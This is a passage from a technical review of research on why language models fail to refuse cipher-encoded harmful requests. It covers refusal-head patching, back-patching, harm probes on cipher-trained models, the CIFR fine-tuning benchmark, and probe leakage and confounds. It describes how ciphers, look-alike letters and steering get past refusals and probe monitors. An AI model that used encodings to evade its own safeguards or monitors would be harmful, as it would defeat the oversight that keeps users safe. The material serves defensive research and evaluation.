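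By the middle layers, harm-related activity is about the same for encoded prompts as for harmless ones. Yin and colleagues found a different pattern with readable jailbreaks, where the middle layers kept much of their response to harmful requests. The cipher's effect appears earlier in the computation, at or before the gate. In Qwen, the later layers show no sign of a delayed refusal either. Using the logit lens, Frank found refusal words for 7% of plain prompts at layer 24 and for 17% at the last two layers. For encoded prompts, the figure did not exceed 2% at any layer.

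### Restoring the gate's output

If refusal fails because the gate does not respond, restoring the gate's plain-text output should bring back some refusals. For each encoded request, Frank replaced the activation of Phi's gate at the last token of the prompt with its activation from the plain-text version. An automated rule counted 58 refusals in 120 responses, compared with none for the cipher alone. An earlier trial with eight prompts had produced six refusals.

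The later layers can therefore still produce a refusal when nearly all their input comes from an encoded prompt. The loss of the gate's output is part of why Phi doesn't refuse, but it can't be the whole reason, since about half the prompts still drew no refusal. One head is a small part of what changes, because 47 of Phi's 768 heads depended on the readable text by Frank's threshold.

The count of 58 is uncertain because an automated rule assigned the labels and no person checked them. The rule could label a response a refusal when the model only writes that it can't decode the message, and such responses are more likely with encoded input. The rule can also miss refusals. On Qwen's plain-text responses it found nine, while two human raters working independently found 22 and 44.

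The rescue also does not show why the gate failed to respond. The copied activation already includes the gate's response to the readable request, so refusals could return under any of the four explanations.

The effect is also surprisingly large. In the plain-text sufficiency test, the same head reproduced only 3.3% of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, but the same kind of insertion under the cipher apparently turned almost half the responses into refusals. These numbers needn't agree, because the first is based on the probability of a fixed continuation and the second on the whole response. But the encoded prompts may already have been close to triggering a refusal, perhaps because of the template, so that a small change was enough. A useful control would be to insert the gate's output from a harmless plain-text prompt. If that also produced refusals, the rescue would not depend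 on information about harm.

In Qwen, the rescue produced no refusals, whether Frank restored the gate alone or groups of three, six or ten heads, each time on 120 prompts. But the automated rule had counted only nine refusals in plain text, and the swaps left out the MLP layers and every position except the last. An earlier version of the paper took Qwen's result as a sign that refusal in this model is spread over many heads. The revised version treats it as evidence neither for nor against that idea, which seems right given how few refusals there were to restore.

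Frank also tried to restore the signal one step earlier, by adding the detection direction to the activations on encoded prompts. The type of response did not change at either strength tested (10 and 20). This counts somewhat against the "weakened" explanation, which predicts that refusal returns once the signal is strong enough. The earlier version's explanation, that there was no signal to amplify, doesn't work because the operation adds a fixed vector and needs no existing signal.

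The steering may have been too weak. Adding the direction to Qwen's activations made the model refuse 75% of harmless plain questions about some political topics by a strength of 50, but it never produced a refusal on questions related to Hong Kong. A direction computed from plain text may also affect encoded prompts differently, or the gate may need information that this direction does not contain. With only two strengths tested, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

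### Is the meaning recovered after the gate?

In an earlier abstract, Frank described refusal as "early-commitment". Under this "read too late" explanation, the gate acts at its own layer before deeper layers have finished processing the input, so any encoding that avoids detection there would avoid refusal even if the model worked out the meaning later. The October 2026 revision limits the claim to the tested cipher and leaves open whether the models recover the meaning at all.

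The narrower claim fits the data better. The only real sign of late recovery is in Phi, where encoded harmful requests score like harmless ones at the gate in layer 13 but higher than them in layers 24 to 29, out of 32. In Qwen, scores rise with depth for every kind of prompt. Encoded prompts rose from 5.1 at layer 17 to 47.6 at layer 35 in the pilot, which is less than the rise for harmless prompts, which averaged 7.3 at layer 17 in the pilot and 110.5 at layer 35 in the full test.

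Phi's score may rise in the late layers because the model has partly recovered the request's meaning, or the rise may be a by-product of processing a cipher. By layer 24, a model is preparing the first words of its response, which here is usually an attempt at decoding. If the detection direction responds slightly to talk of codes or hidden messages, the score could rise without the model having recovered any of the request's meaning.

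Encoding the harmless requests would help decide between these readings. If Phi's score rose equally for harmful and harmless encoded requests, the rise would not reflect harm. Fang and colleagues' random word replacements would be a second control, because they look encoded but can't be decoded. In their logit-lens test, Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the replacement words grew only when the replacements were consistent. A similar comparison in Phi would show whether the late rise depends on the text being decodable.

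### How to test for late recovery

The rescue experiment imported information from plain text, but a test of late recovery should use only information that the model has extracted from the encoded prompt by itself. *Back-patching* does this by saving an activation from a late layer and inserting it into an earlier layer during a second run on the same prompt. If the late layers had recovered something that the earlier layers needed, the model should perform better on the second run. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) used back-patching on questions that require two steps of recall and found that it made models more likely to complete the second step.

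*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) used back-patching to show that models sometimes resolve the meaning of an ordinary word too late. In one example, the prompt mentions a fishing rod and then a bank, and asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. To answer correctly, Gemma 2 9B must use "rod" to interpret "bank" before the tokens of the question draw on that word. Adding unrelated sentences to the prompt led the model to make many more mistakes.

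Several measurements suggested that the word's meaning could affect the answer only within a limited range of layers. Later tokens attended most to "bank" in the middle layers. The logit lens revealed the model's answer from about layer 20, roughly halfway through. When Lepori and colleagues blocked attention to the fishing rod, accuracy fell only if they did so in the first half of the layers. If the model worked out the right sense of "bank" after that, its answer did not change.

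Copying the late activation for "bank" into an earlier layer improved accuracy. The same operation also helped in tests about renamed capital cities and people's gender, while adding random noise helped far less. To check whether the gains came only from extra processing, the researchers also held the copied activation fixed through all the layers in between, and got similar results. The gains are probably larger than anyone could achieve in practice, because a pair of questions counted as correct if any combination of layers worked.

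Giving a model the same content in two formats is a closer parallel to encoding text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models (7 to 12 billion parameters) the same tasks as text and as images, such as counting the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. The models were usually more accurate with text. The activations for an image came to resemble those for the corresponding text only in later layers, after the model had moved information from the image to the question's tokens.

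Back-patching the image activations raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. Back-patching text prompts gave smaller gains in roughly 79% of cases, so extra processing does not explain most of the benefit. A model can therefore perform worse on an unfamiliar format because it converts the input into a familiar form too late. But about two thirds of the gap remained, so either late conversion was not the main problem even for images, or back-patching only partly corrects it.

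Frank does not report the equivalent experiment for the cipher, which would copy Phi's activations for the encoded request from layers 24 to 29 into a layer before the gate. If the model then refused harmful encoded requests but not harmless ones, that would be strong evidence for "read too late", because the encoded prompt would have supplied all the information. A failure would be less informative, because early layers may be unable to use activations from late ones, and the relevant content might be at other token positions.

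### Which explanation fits best

Encoded prompts score lower than plain harmful ones at the gate layer, which counts against the "unused" explanation. This evidence covers only the direction that Frank measured. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions, and a signal along some other direction would not show up in these scores. A related projection was also a poor predictor of whether Phi refused a particular prompt. Its correlation with refusal was 0.43 across 96 human-scored results from several interventions, but about zero within each intervention.

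The results for Phi are compatible with "not read", "read too late" and "weakened", but "not read" deserves more weight than the idea of early commitment suggests. "Read too late" requires the model to decode the request eventually, which Phi may never have done. All three models are small, and a random substitution is probably harder for them than ROT13, which appears in ordinary training text. In tests by Orgad and colleagues, even Qwen2.5-32B could not decode ROT13. The models in Frank's study wrote out decoding steps, but Maddula found that small models often claim to have decoded text that they have misread.

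The result may also be specific to this cipher. Frank tested base64 and Chinese character substitutions only on Qwen, with eight political prompts. Both lowered the score, but the substitutions lowered it less, apparently because some characters stayed unchanged and still triggered partial detection. An encoding that leaves parts of the request readable could therefore just weaken the signal that a full cipher eliminates.

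Larger models might have more layers in which to decode a request before refusal is settled. Frank screened nine further models, with up to 72 billion parameters, for heads that behave like gates. In all four pairs of smaller and larger models from the same family, the best candidate was relatively deeper in the larger model. In Qwen3, it was 47% of the way through the layers in the 8B model and 88% in the 32B model. If these deeper heads do start refusal, a large model could recover the request's meaning fairly late and still refuse.

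That prediction is tentative because the screen did not include knockouts or check whether the heads affect refusals. The choice of candidate can also be unstable. In a Llama model, the best candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the number of prompts from 16 to 120. No one has yet run the cipher test on the larger models, which are more likely to decode it. Researchers could also make sure that a model can read the cipher by training it to do so before measuring its harm signal.

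## Harm probes on models that have been trained to read a cipher

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can teach a model a cipher it previously could not read. This allows a before-and-after test. Researchers train a harm probe on the original model and apply it while that model processes encoded text. They then teach the model the cipher and apply the same probe to the same text. The text's length, unusual tokens and surrounding wording are the same in both runs, so they can't explain a difference in the results. If the probe separates harmful from harmless items only in the second run, the new signal must depend on something the model learned, most likely how to read the cipher.

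### The same text before and after

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B with five ciphers that are rare in ordinary training text. They trained a linear probe on the original model to detect requests for help with biological weapons, and did not retrain the probe after the model learned a cipher. The table shows the probe's AUROC.

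| Cipher | "cake" becomes | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character codes | 99_97_107_101 | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Fixed reordering within words | ekac | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Grid coordinates | Two digits per letter | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Swapping neighbouring letters | acek | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Random letter substitution | Four other letters | 0.615 | 0.987 |

The same probe scored 0.999 on plain text, so it ranked about one pair in 1,000 wrongly there, compared with between one and three in 100 after the model had learned a cipher. Three other kinds of probe, which combine the scores of individual tokens differently, gave similar results, scoring 0.57 to 0.67 before the model learned a cipher and 0.96 to 0.99 after.

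He and colleagues describe the earlier scores as near chance, but most are around 0.6, so the original model probably picked up a little information related to harm. All five ciphers preserve some clues, such as message length. Swapping neighbouring letters preserves more than most, because one-letter words stay the same and longer words with an odd number of letters keep their last letter. Three of the four probes had their highest "before" score on this cipher.

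Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the probe's score could in principle rise for reasons unrelated to reading the cipher. But fine-tuning usually changes probe performance by much less than the rise of about 0.36 in He and colleagues' test. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two fine-tuned successors of each. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the main test set changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. A more direct control would be to test a model that had learned one cipher on text in another, but He and colleagues do not report one.

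A probe trained on ordinary text might not work on encoded text, since the model could have developed a separate representation for each cipher. Fang and Marks offer a possible explanation for why such a probe could work, based on their model that reasons in ROT13. They compared the model's activations on a plain name, such as "Sally Ride", with its activations during encoded reasoning. The two were most similar where the reasoning mentioned that person, and the effect was strongest around layer 20 of 80. The model seems to have linked the encoded words to representations it already had.

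The training method may have encouraged this. Fang and Marks and He et al. both used low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change. Fang and Marks warn that it may preserve much of the original model's activation space. A model that learned base64 during its original training had no such restriction and may represent encoded text differently.

### Recovering the harm or only the topic

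The jump in AUROC is strong evidence that the model recovered something from the encoded text, but weaker evidence that it recognised harm, because the harmful and harmless test items probably differed in topic.

He and colleagues had two biology test sets, and the plain-text score of 0.999 suggests that the cipher test used the easier one. That set's harmful items are about 7,000 exchanges from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) in which people tried to obtain dangerous scientific information. Its 11,000 harmless items come from a public collection of everyday chatbot conversations. A probe could separate most of the harmful items from the harmless ones just by detecting whether the topic is dangerous science.

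The second test set is harder because its harmful and harmless conversations are both about biology. He and colleagues compared the two sets in plain text, using a version of AUROC that counts only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.96 on the first set and 0.68 on the second. A model might therefore have done well in the cipher test by decoding only enough of a message to register its topic, without reading the request.

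Wording may also have helped the probe. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then replaced the dangerous part of each harmful prompt, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B correctly labelled at most 25% of these prompts harmless. The probes had learned to recognise how harmful requests are usually phrased, and when the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy on two of the four prompt collections rose to at least 96%.

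Some harm probes are less shallow. Tsatsos tested probes on safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as prompts about killing a computer process and killing a person. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.73. But on a second test set, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The signal that returned in He and colleagues' experiment is probably a similar mixture of harm, topic and phrasing.

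He and colleagues describe applying each cipher to the user's text but do not specifically say that this included the harmless conversations. It probably did, since five ciphers that look very different gave almost the same score before the model learned them. The probe also could not have learned that these ciphers indicate harm, because it was trained before the model learned any of them.

### A probe trained on several ciphers

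In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) took the perspective of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. Their benchmark, CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness), tests whether a monitor can catch harmful encoded requests without flagging ordinary use. They fine-tuned some copies of Llama-3.1-70B on ciphers and others on ordinary tasks such as following instructions or predicting what a protein does.

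They recommend monitoring with a linear probe that reads one activation, at the last token in layer 32 of 80. Unlike He and colleagues, they trained the probe on activations from several fine-tuned copies of the model, including four that had learned ciphers. They tested it on three other ciphers. None of the test requests had appeared in the probe's training data, so it could not succeed by recognising them.

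| Cipher held out of probe training | Closest cipher in training | Harmful requests detected |
|---|---|---|
| A new random letter substitution | Two other random substitutions | 96.8% |
| Words hidden in lines of verse | A similar verse scheme | 99.3% |
| Grid coordinates | None of the same family | 99.5% |

Grid coordinates are only partly new, because the training ciphers included character codes, which also turn a message into a long string of digits.

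When Youstra and colleagues trained the probe on plain text alone, it did poorly on unseen ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to its training data greatly improved detection, and each further family helped a little more. They infer that the model represents harm in a way that does not depend on the cipher.

### Cipher or harm?

That inference requires comparing harmful with harmless requests to the cipher-trained copies, but the benchmark includes only harmful ones. Youstra and colleagues left out harmless requests because they chose not to define what harmless use of those copies would look like.

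| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Tested | Tested |
| Encoded text | Not tested | Tested |

Every encoded item in the benchmark is harmful, so a probe that detects ciphers would classify all of them correctly. It would also need to detect harmful requests in plain text, and a linear probe can do both by adding two cues. Suppose it adds one point for signs of harm and one for signs of encoding, and flags any item that scores at least one. It would classify every item in the benchmark correctly, flagging all harmful requests in either format and no harmless requests in plain text. It would also flag "bake a cake" in any cipher, but the benchmark has no harmless encoded items that would reveal this mistake.

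Youstra and colleagues also tested a monitor that had not learned the ciphers, a Claude model told to look for harmful content and to reject encrypted messages. It caught 100% of the requests in the five ciphers that turn text into obvious gibberish or digits, but only 46% and 81% in the two verse schemes, which look like ordinary writing. A monitor can therefore score highly on the first five ciphers without understanding any of the requests.

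The probe did much better on verse, scoring 99.3% on the scheme it had not seen. Strange characters cannot explain this, but the recognisable format of short verse lines might, and the training data contained a closely related scheme. The fine-tuned copies also have different weights, so the probe could partly have learned which activations come from a model that has been taught a cipher.

The same problem affects the result about training on plain text. Training on plain text alone doesn't teach a probe to associate encoding with harm. If researchers add one family of ciphers and every example is harmful, the probe can learn that association, which will also work on most other ciphers. A large improvement after the first family could therefore mean that the probe is detecting ciphers, or that encoded harm lies along a slightly different direction from plain harm, as Youstra and colleagues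 suggest. Testing the probe on harmless encoded requests would distinguish the two explanations.

Probes worked well in most layers and got worse only near the very start and end of the network. We can't tell from this whether they detected harm or only the cipher, because a cipher detector at the last token should also do poorly in the early layers, where attention has not yet brought much information to that token from the rest of the message.

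### Hundreds of harm directions

Youstra and colleagues also asked how many separate directions carry the harm signal. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another to what was left, and repeated this 500 times, so that each direction was at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first 100 predicted harm perfectly, and later ones did better than chance until about the 300th. They conclude that harm occupies a many-dimensional region of activation space, so a monitor or safeguard that relies on one direction could miss some of it.

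But a single underlying property can produce many such directions. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) explains that a label that depends on one hidden quantity can be predicted from many coordinates if the activations mix that quantity with others. For example, let *h* be 10 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, let *n* be an unrelated quantity between −1 and 1, and let the activation be (*h* + *n*, *n*). Projecting onto (1, −1) gives *h*, which separates the requests perfectly. Projecting onto the perpendicular direction, (1, 1), gives *h* + 2*n*, which lies between 8 and 12 for harmful requests and between −2 and 2 for harmless ones, so it also separates them perfectly. The count is two, although only *h* carries information about harm.

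Real activations contain thousands of numbers, which allows many more repetitions. Some of the 300 directions could also separate encoded text from plain text, since the two differ in many ways.

Youstra and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour by pushing the activations along one direction at a time. Strong pushes could make the model answer a harmful request that it normally refused, and caused no meaningful change on a harmless one. However, in the examples they give for the first direction, a strong push either way had this effect. If the direction represented harm, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. The pushes may instead have disrupted the model's processing, and a comparison with equally strong pushes along random directions would help to show whether they did.

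### Why the two studies disagree about plain-text probes

The probe built by He and colleagues worked on five ciphers even though it was not trained on any of them. Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text was not good enough. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

Different measures might account for much of the disagreement. He et al. report AUROC, while Youstra et al. report accuracy, which depends on a threshold. If a cipher lowered every score by the same amount, as in the two-number example near the start, the probe would look excellent by AUROC but useless by accuracy.

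Shifts like this happen between sets of plain-text prompts. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another source, although the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.84. Youstra and colleagues' data can't show whether the same thing happened with ciphers, because it has no harmless encoded requests, which are needed to calculate an AUROC.

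The probes also read different parts of the model. He and colleagues' probe scores every token using the attention outputs of all the layers. It averages these scores over windows of 16 tokens and is trained on the mean of the eight highest windows. Youstra and colleagues' probe uses one token in one layer. That token may be a fragment of cipher text or the end of a line of verse, which is unlike anything in plain-text training. Probes that read more of the model do better on readable text too. Cunningham and colleagues found that performance on Claude Sonnet 4 fell as they used fewer layers.

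Training data may also matter. He and colleagues' probe was meant to detect one kind of danger, with distinctive vocabulary, while CIFR's harmful requests cover many kinds. The biology training data also came from work on attempts to disguise harmful content. He and colleagues do not say that it included these five ciphers, but it may have contained more unusual text than a training set made up only of direct requests.

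Model size is a less likely explanation. Youstra and colleagues found that smaller models, including Llama-3.1-8B, answered science questions in a cipher poorly even after learning it. If the ability to read the cipher were the main limit, a plain-text probe should have done worse on the 8-billion-parameter model than on the 70-billion-parameter one. But recognising a dangerous topic may need much less understanding than answering a science question, so the smaller model could have read the cipher well enough for the probe to work.

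### Reading the request or reading the answer

Both studies leave some doubt about whether the probes detected harm in the request or in the model's answer. A signal that appears only in the answer does not show what the model represented when it could have refused. The same doubt applies to Chua and colleagues' readable jailbreaks, where the harm signal returned during the reply.

Youstra and colleagues describe collecting the last-token activation for each "prompt (and completion)". When the input included the completion, that token came at the end of the model's answer. Detecting harm there could help a company catch misuse, but it would not explain why the model did not refuse, because the model had already answered.

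He and colleagues trained their probe on whole exchanges, with one label for each request and its answer. In Cunningham and colleagues' original design, the probe can score a harmless-looking opening low and harmful content later in the exchange high. Taking the highest-scoring windows has a similar effect, so an exchange can get a high score from its answer alone.

Before the model learned the cipher, the probe scored 0.61 on the cipher test. If the test items had included answers in plain English, the model could have read them, and the probe should have scored far higher. The items must therefore have contained either no answers or answers that the model could not read. The signal came from the request if there were no answers, but it could have come from either the request or the answer if the answers were encoded. He and colleagues' probe produces a score at every token, so reporting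 the score at the end of the request would show which part the signal came from.

Even then, their probe would not show whether the signal formed early enough to affect refusal, because it combines all the layers and would count a signal found only in the last few as much as an earlier one. Youstra and colleagues' choice of layer 32 is better suited to this question, but only if the activation comes from the end of the request and the probe is detecting harm.

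### What this means for "not read" and "unused"

Results from He and colleagues are good evidence that probes sometimes fail to detect harm in encoded requests because the model has not read them. Before Llama-3.1-8B learned the ciphers, a probe that worked almost perfectly on plain text found very little harm signal in the encoded versions. After the model learned to read them, the same probe detected the signal, so there is little reason to assume that it was present earlier in a form the probe did not recognise.

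Frank's experiment used a random letter substitution on three small models without first teaching it to them. He et al.'s probes scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on the same type of cipher before Llama had learned it. He et al. tested a different model, but their result makes it more likely that Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B missed the harm because they could not read the requests, and less likely that they read them too late.

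The evidence that the model doesn't use the harm signal is much weaker. He and colleagues' AUROCs are equally compatible with a weakened signal, and they did not report how often the model refused the requests.

Youstra and colleagues dropped any cipher in which the model could not produce a harmful answer, so their copies did give harmful answers in the ciphers that remained. Their probe also flagged nearly all the requests. The copies may have registered the harm without acting on it, or the probe may have detected the cipher or the answer instead. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal, even when the training data are harmless, and Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal can survive when fine-tuning makes a model accept harmful instructions. A copy that recognised the harm and answered anyway might therefore have done so because of its training rather than because the request was encoded.

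To separate these effects, researchers could give a cipher-trained model matched harmful and harmless requests in plain text and in the cipher. They would count refusals and measure the strength of the harm signal at the end of each request, in the layers before refusal is decided. If the model refused the harmful requests in plain text but answered them in the cipher, and the harm signal was equally strong in both, the best explanation would be that the model registered the harm in the encoded requests but did not use that signal to decide whether to refuse.

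## Whether a plain-text harm direction carries over to encodings a model already reads

Fine-tuning changes a model, so copies trained on a cipher can't show what an ordinary model does with an encoding it already reads. A more direct test is to fit a harm direction on plain-text requests and apply it, unchanged, to encoded requests in an unmodified model. Look-alike letters suit this test because the four models Zhang and colleagues studied could restate most requests written in them. If the direction still separated harmful from harmless requests, the models would be registering harm despite the encoding, whether or not they refused.

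Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and the direction separated the encoded requests almost perfectly on all four models. They later withdrew the result because they had fitted the direction on the plain versions of the same requests.

### How the leak works

When Zhang and colleagues excluded the test requests from the training data, AUROC on encoded requests fell to between 0.618 and 0.811. On every model, this was lower than a plain-text probe scored on unseen plain requests. With the amount of training data held equal, including the test requests in training raised AUROC by between 0.19 and 0.38.

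An example with meaningless labels shows where the extra score comes from. Suppose a model's activation for each of four recipes consists of four numbers, and a researcher tosses a coin to label each recipe heads or tails. The model can read the encoding, so the activation for each encoded recipe is close to the one for its plain version.

| Recipe | Coin | Plain activation | Encoded activation | Encoded score, all four in the fit | Encoded score, only cake and soup in the fit |
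|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Heads | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Soup | Tails | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Bread | Tails | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Salad | Heads | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.6 | 0 |

The difference between the heads and tails averages for the plain-text recipes, doubled to avoid fractions, is (1, −1, −1, 1). Along this direction, both encoded heads recipes score 0.6 and both encoded tails recipes score −0.6, so the AUROC is 1.0. But the coin tosses have nothing to do with the recipes' content. The direction only reflects which toss each recipe was given, and each encoded recipe is similar enough to its plain version to get the matching score. If the researcher fits the direction on cake and soup alone, it becomes (1, −1, 0, 0), and bread and salad both score zero, which is no better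 than guessing.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, more than enough to store the labels of 200 requests. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same leak can affect any test whose second set of items is a transformed copy of the first, and that this is the usual design. Youstra and colleagues avoided the leak by keeping their test requests out of the probe's training data.

The withdrawn score is still weak evidence that the models read the encoded requests. The leak works only if an encoded request produces an activation similar to that of its plain version, so the models must have retained something specific to each request. This could be its meaning, but it could also be its length, its punctuation or the letters the encoding left unchanged.

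### Length, shuffled labels and unreadable encodings

Holding requests out removes the leak, but a probe can still use other clues, such as length. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654 on these requests, and longer requests stay longer under every encoding that Zhang and colleagues used. The lowest held-out score is 0.618, with a margin of error of at least 0.08 for 100 requests in each set, so on at least one model the direction did no better than a character count would. The highest score, 0.811, is too far above 0.654 for length to be the likely explanation.

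A common way to check a probe is to shuffle the labels many times and see whether its score on the real labels beats its scores on the shuffled ones. Zhang and colleagues applied this check to a separate probe, fitted on plain text to detect whether a model had recovered the content of encoded text. The probe passed on 14 of 15 encodings. But a probe that detected only length would also pass, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with length too.

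Encodings the model can't read provide a stricter check, because a probe's score on them must come from something other than decoded content, such as length or punctuation. Zhang and colleagues set a floor at the average score on unreadable encodings plus two standard deviations. If a probe scored 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66 on three unreadable encodings, the floor would be 0.68, and a score of 0.67 on a readable encoding would fail even if it easily beat the shuffled labels. Only two of the 15 encodings passed.

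The cipher experiment by He and colleagues includes a similar baseline, since their probes scored about 0.6 before the model had learned the ciphers. A model at the start of training can also provide a baseline. Maruyama and Pace, in an exploratory report posted on LessWrong, computed harm directions throughout the training of Olmo 3 7B and found AUROCs of about 0.9 near the start, when the model could not have understood anything. After they had the test prompts reworded, the early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. Most of the original score had come from words that the training and test prompts shared.

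However, the unreadable-encoding floor doesn't detect item leakage. In the recipe example, an unreadable encoding might give every recipe the activation (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). All four would score zero, so the floor would be near 0.5, well below the leaked score of 1.0. Leakage is greatest for the encodings that a model reads best, which are also the ones of most interest.

Zhang and colleagues' shuffled-label test did not detect the leak either. A version that refits the direction for each shuffled labelling, then scores the encoded items against those same labels, should detect it. In the recipe example, any labelling with two heads and two tails would give a perfect score, showing that the score does not depend on what the labels mean.

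### Alarming words and partial reading

Wang and colleagues' probes, like those Tsatsos tested, often reacted to alarming words in harmless prompts. They flagged between 40% and 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection built around such words. Zhang and colleagues used XSTest prompts as a control for their content probe.

This control is particularly important for encoded text, because a model might recover a few words without recovering the whole request. With look-alike letters, it may not need to decode those words. Among lower-case letters, the encoding replaces only a, c, e, i, j, o, p, s, x and y, so "gun" and "drug" stay unchanged. JailbreakBench reduces this problem by pairing requests on the same theme, but the harmful request in a pair could still contain more of these words.

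Researchers also need a sound way to decide which encodings a model can read. Zhang and colleagues at first required the model's answer to match the original text exactly or contain it. When they allowed small errors, 328 results on two models changed from failure to success. But a loose rule can count failures as successes. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content, notes that a decoded answer can share 90% of its characters with the original and still lack the harmful part, if both contain the same surrounding instructions. Its main rule therefore also requires the answer to contain at least 60% of the original's content words.

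### Harm probes also fail on readable text

The held-out scores are lower than the plain-text scores, which suggests that encoding weakens the harm signal. But harm probes often do worse on new text even when the model can read it well, so some of the drop may be unrelated to decoding.

Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B that was 99.5% accurate on new prompts from the collections it was trained on. It caught only 29% of the harmful requests in one unfamiliar collection and 42% in another. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter version caught even fewer, 13% and 17%. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar collections, so their high scores there didn't require any understanding of harm.

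These figures probably overstate how much of the harm signal disappears. The Llama-3.1-8B probe called most new prompts harmless, including 86% of those that were, which is what would happen if the new collections lowered every score. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on several collections and tested them on one they had left out, using a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked harmful requests from HarmBench above harmless prompts about 81% of the time. Wang and colleagues' probe caught 29% of the harmful requests from HarmBench. The two probes had different training data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the ranking can remain when a fixed threshold fails.

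Wording around a request can also change the ranking. David and Fomin added a sentence after each prompt asking the model to read the message carefully. This hardly changed the average score, but on one collection it reduced the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.63. Zhang and colleagues put their encoded requests inside a template but not their plain ones, so the template, rather than the encoding, could account for part of the drop they found.

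Asking the model to classify the message helped more consistently. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average AUROC by 0.038 when the classes were "malicious" and "benign", and by 0.036 when they were "A" and "B". David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. A fixed closing sentence could still help in tests of encoded requests, because the probe would read the same final token whether the request ended in a word or an equals sign.

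Small character edits can lower a probe's performance even when the prompt remains easy to read. *Latent Undertow* (2026) made an average of 3.3 character edits per prompt, such as a typo in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. The reported performance of a probe trained on clean text fell by 0.55 to 12 percentage points. Substituting look-alike letters changes far more characters.

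Some probes respond to words that have no clear link to harm. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, each for one category of harm. The highest-scoring words for the weapons probe in one layer included "the" and "Halifax". The probes' average accuracy fell from 90% on familiar data to 65% on a mixture of unfamiliar harmful requests and school maths problems. A probe that responds to such words could easily score a request and its encoded version differently, even if the model interpreted both correctly.

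### Weakened or unused

The "unused" explanation requires the harm signal to be as strong as it is in plain text, and the held-out scores are evidence against that. The AUROC fell, which would not have happened if every score had dropped by the same amount, so some harmful requests must have fallen below harmless ones they previously outranked. Zhang and colleagues say this suggests that the representation is degraded rather than intact but not used in refusal, though they decline to claim either. They had only 100 requests in each set and did not test the direction's causal effects.

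Their caution seems right, partly because the harm signal could have moved to another direction without becoming weaker. Suppose two encoded harmful requests have activations (1, 4) and (1, 5), and two harmless ones have (2, 1) and (2, 2). Along the plain-text direction from the earlier example, (3, 1), the harmful requests score 7 and 8, and so do the harmless ones. The AUROC is 0.5, even though the second number in each pair separates the two sets perfectly. If refusal depends only on the plain-text direction, such a model would represent harm clearly, but this would not affect its answer. Researchers could check for this by fitting a probe on some encoded requests and testing it on others.

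Zhang and colleagues also chose the layers and token positions using the same 200 requests, so the held-out scores may be somewhat too high. They give the scores only as a range, so readers can't tell which model had which score. This matters because Llama-3.1-8B had no harm gap on look-alikes, while Qwen2.5-7B kept a large one. If Llama scored as high as Qwen, it would be hard to attribute the difference in their refusals to a weaker harm signal in Llama.

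The harmful and harmless items in He and colleagues' experiment probably differed in topic, so its much higher scores don't show that the harm signal survives better in that experiment.

An intervention would provide better evidence. Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction by testing its effect on the model's behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their probe doesn't meet this standard. Researchers could remove the plain-text harm direction while Qwen processes requests in look-alike letters. If Qwen's harm gap shrank, and removing random directions didn't shrink it, then Qwen must use the plain-text direction to decide which encoded requests to refuse.

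Tülu-3-8B with bold letters would be a good case for testing whether the harm signal is too weak or the model doesn't use it, since the model refused less than half as many harmful requests in bold as in plain text. Researchers could set the harm score of each bold request to the score of its plain version. If the model then refused harmful requests again, the signal had been too weak. If it didn't, even though the same change in score affects refusal in plain text, that would support the explanation that the model doesn't use the signal in bold text. Each harmless request would also need to be set to its own plain-text score, because adding a fixed amount of the harm direction can make a model refuse anything.

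### Classifiers and probes built for use

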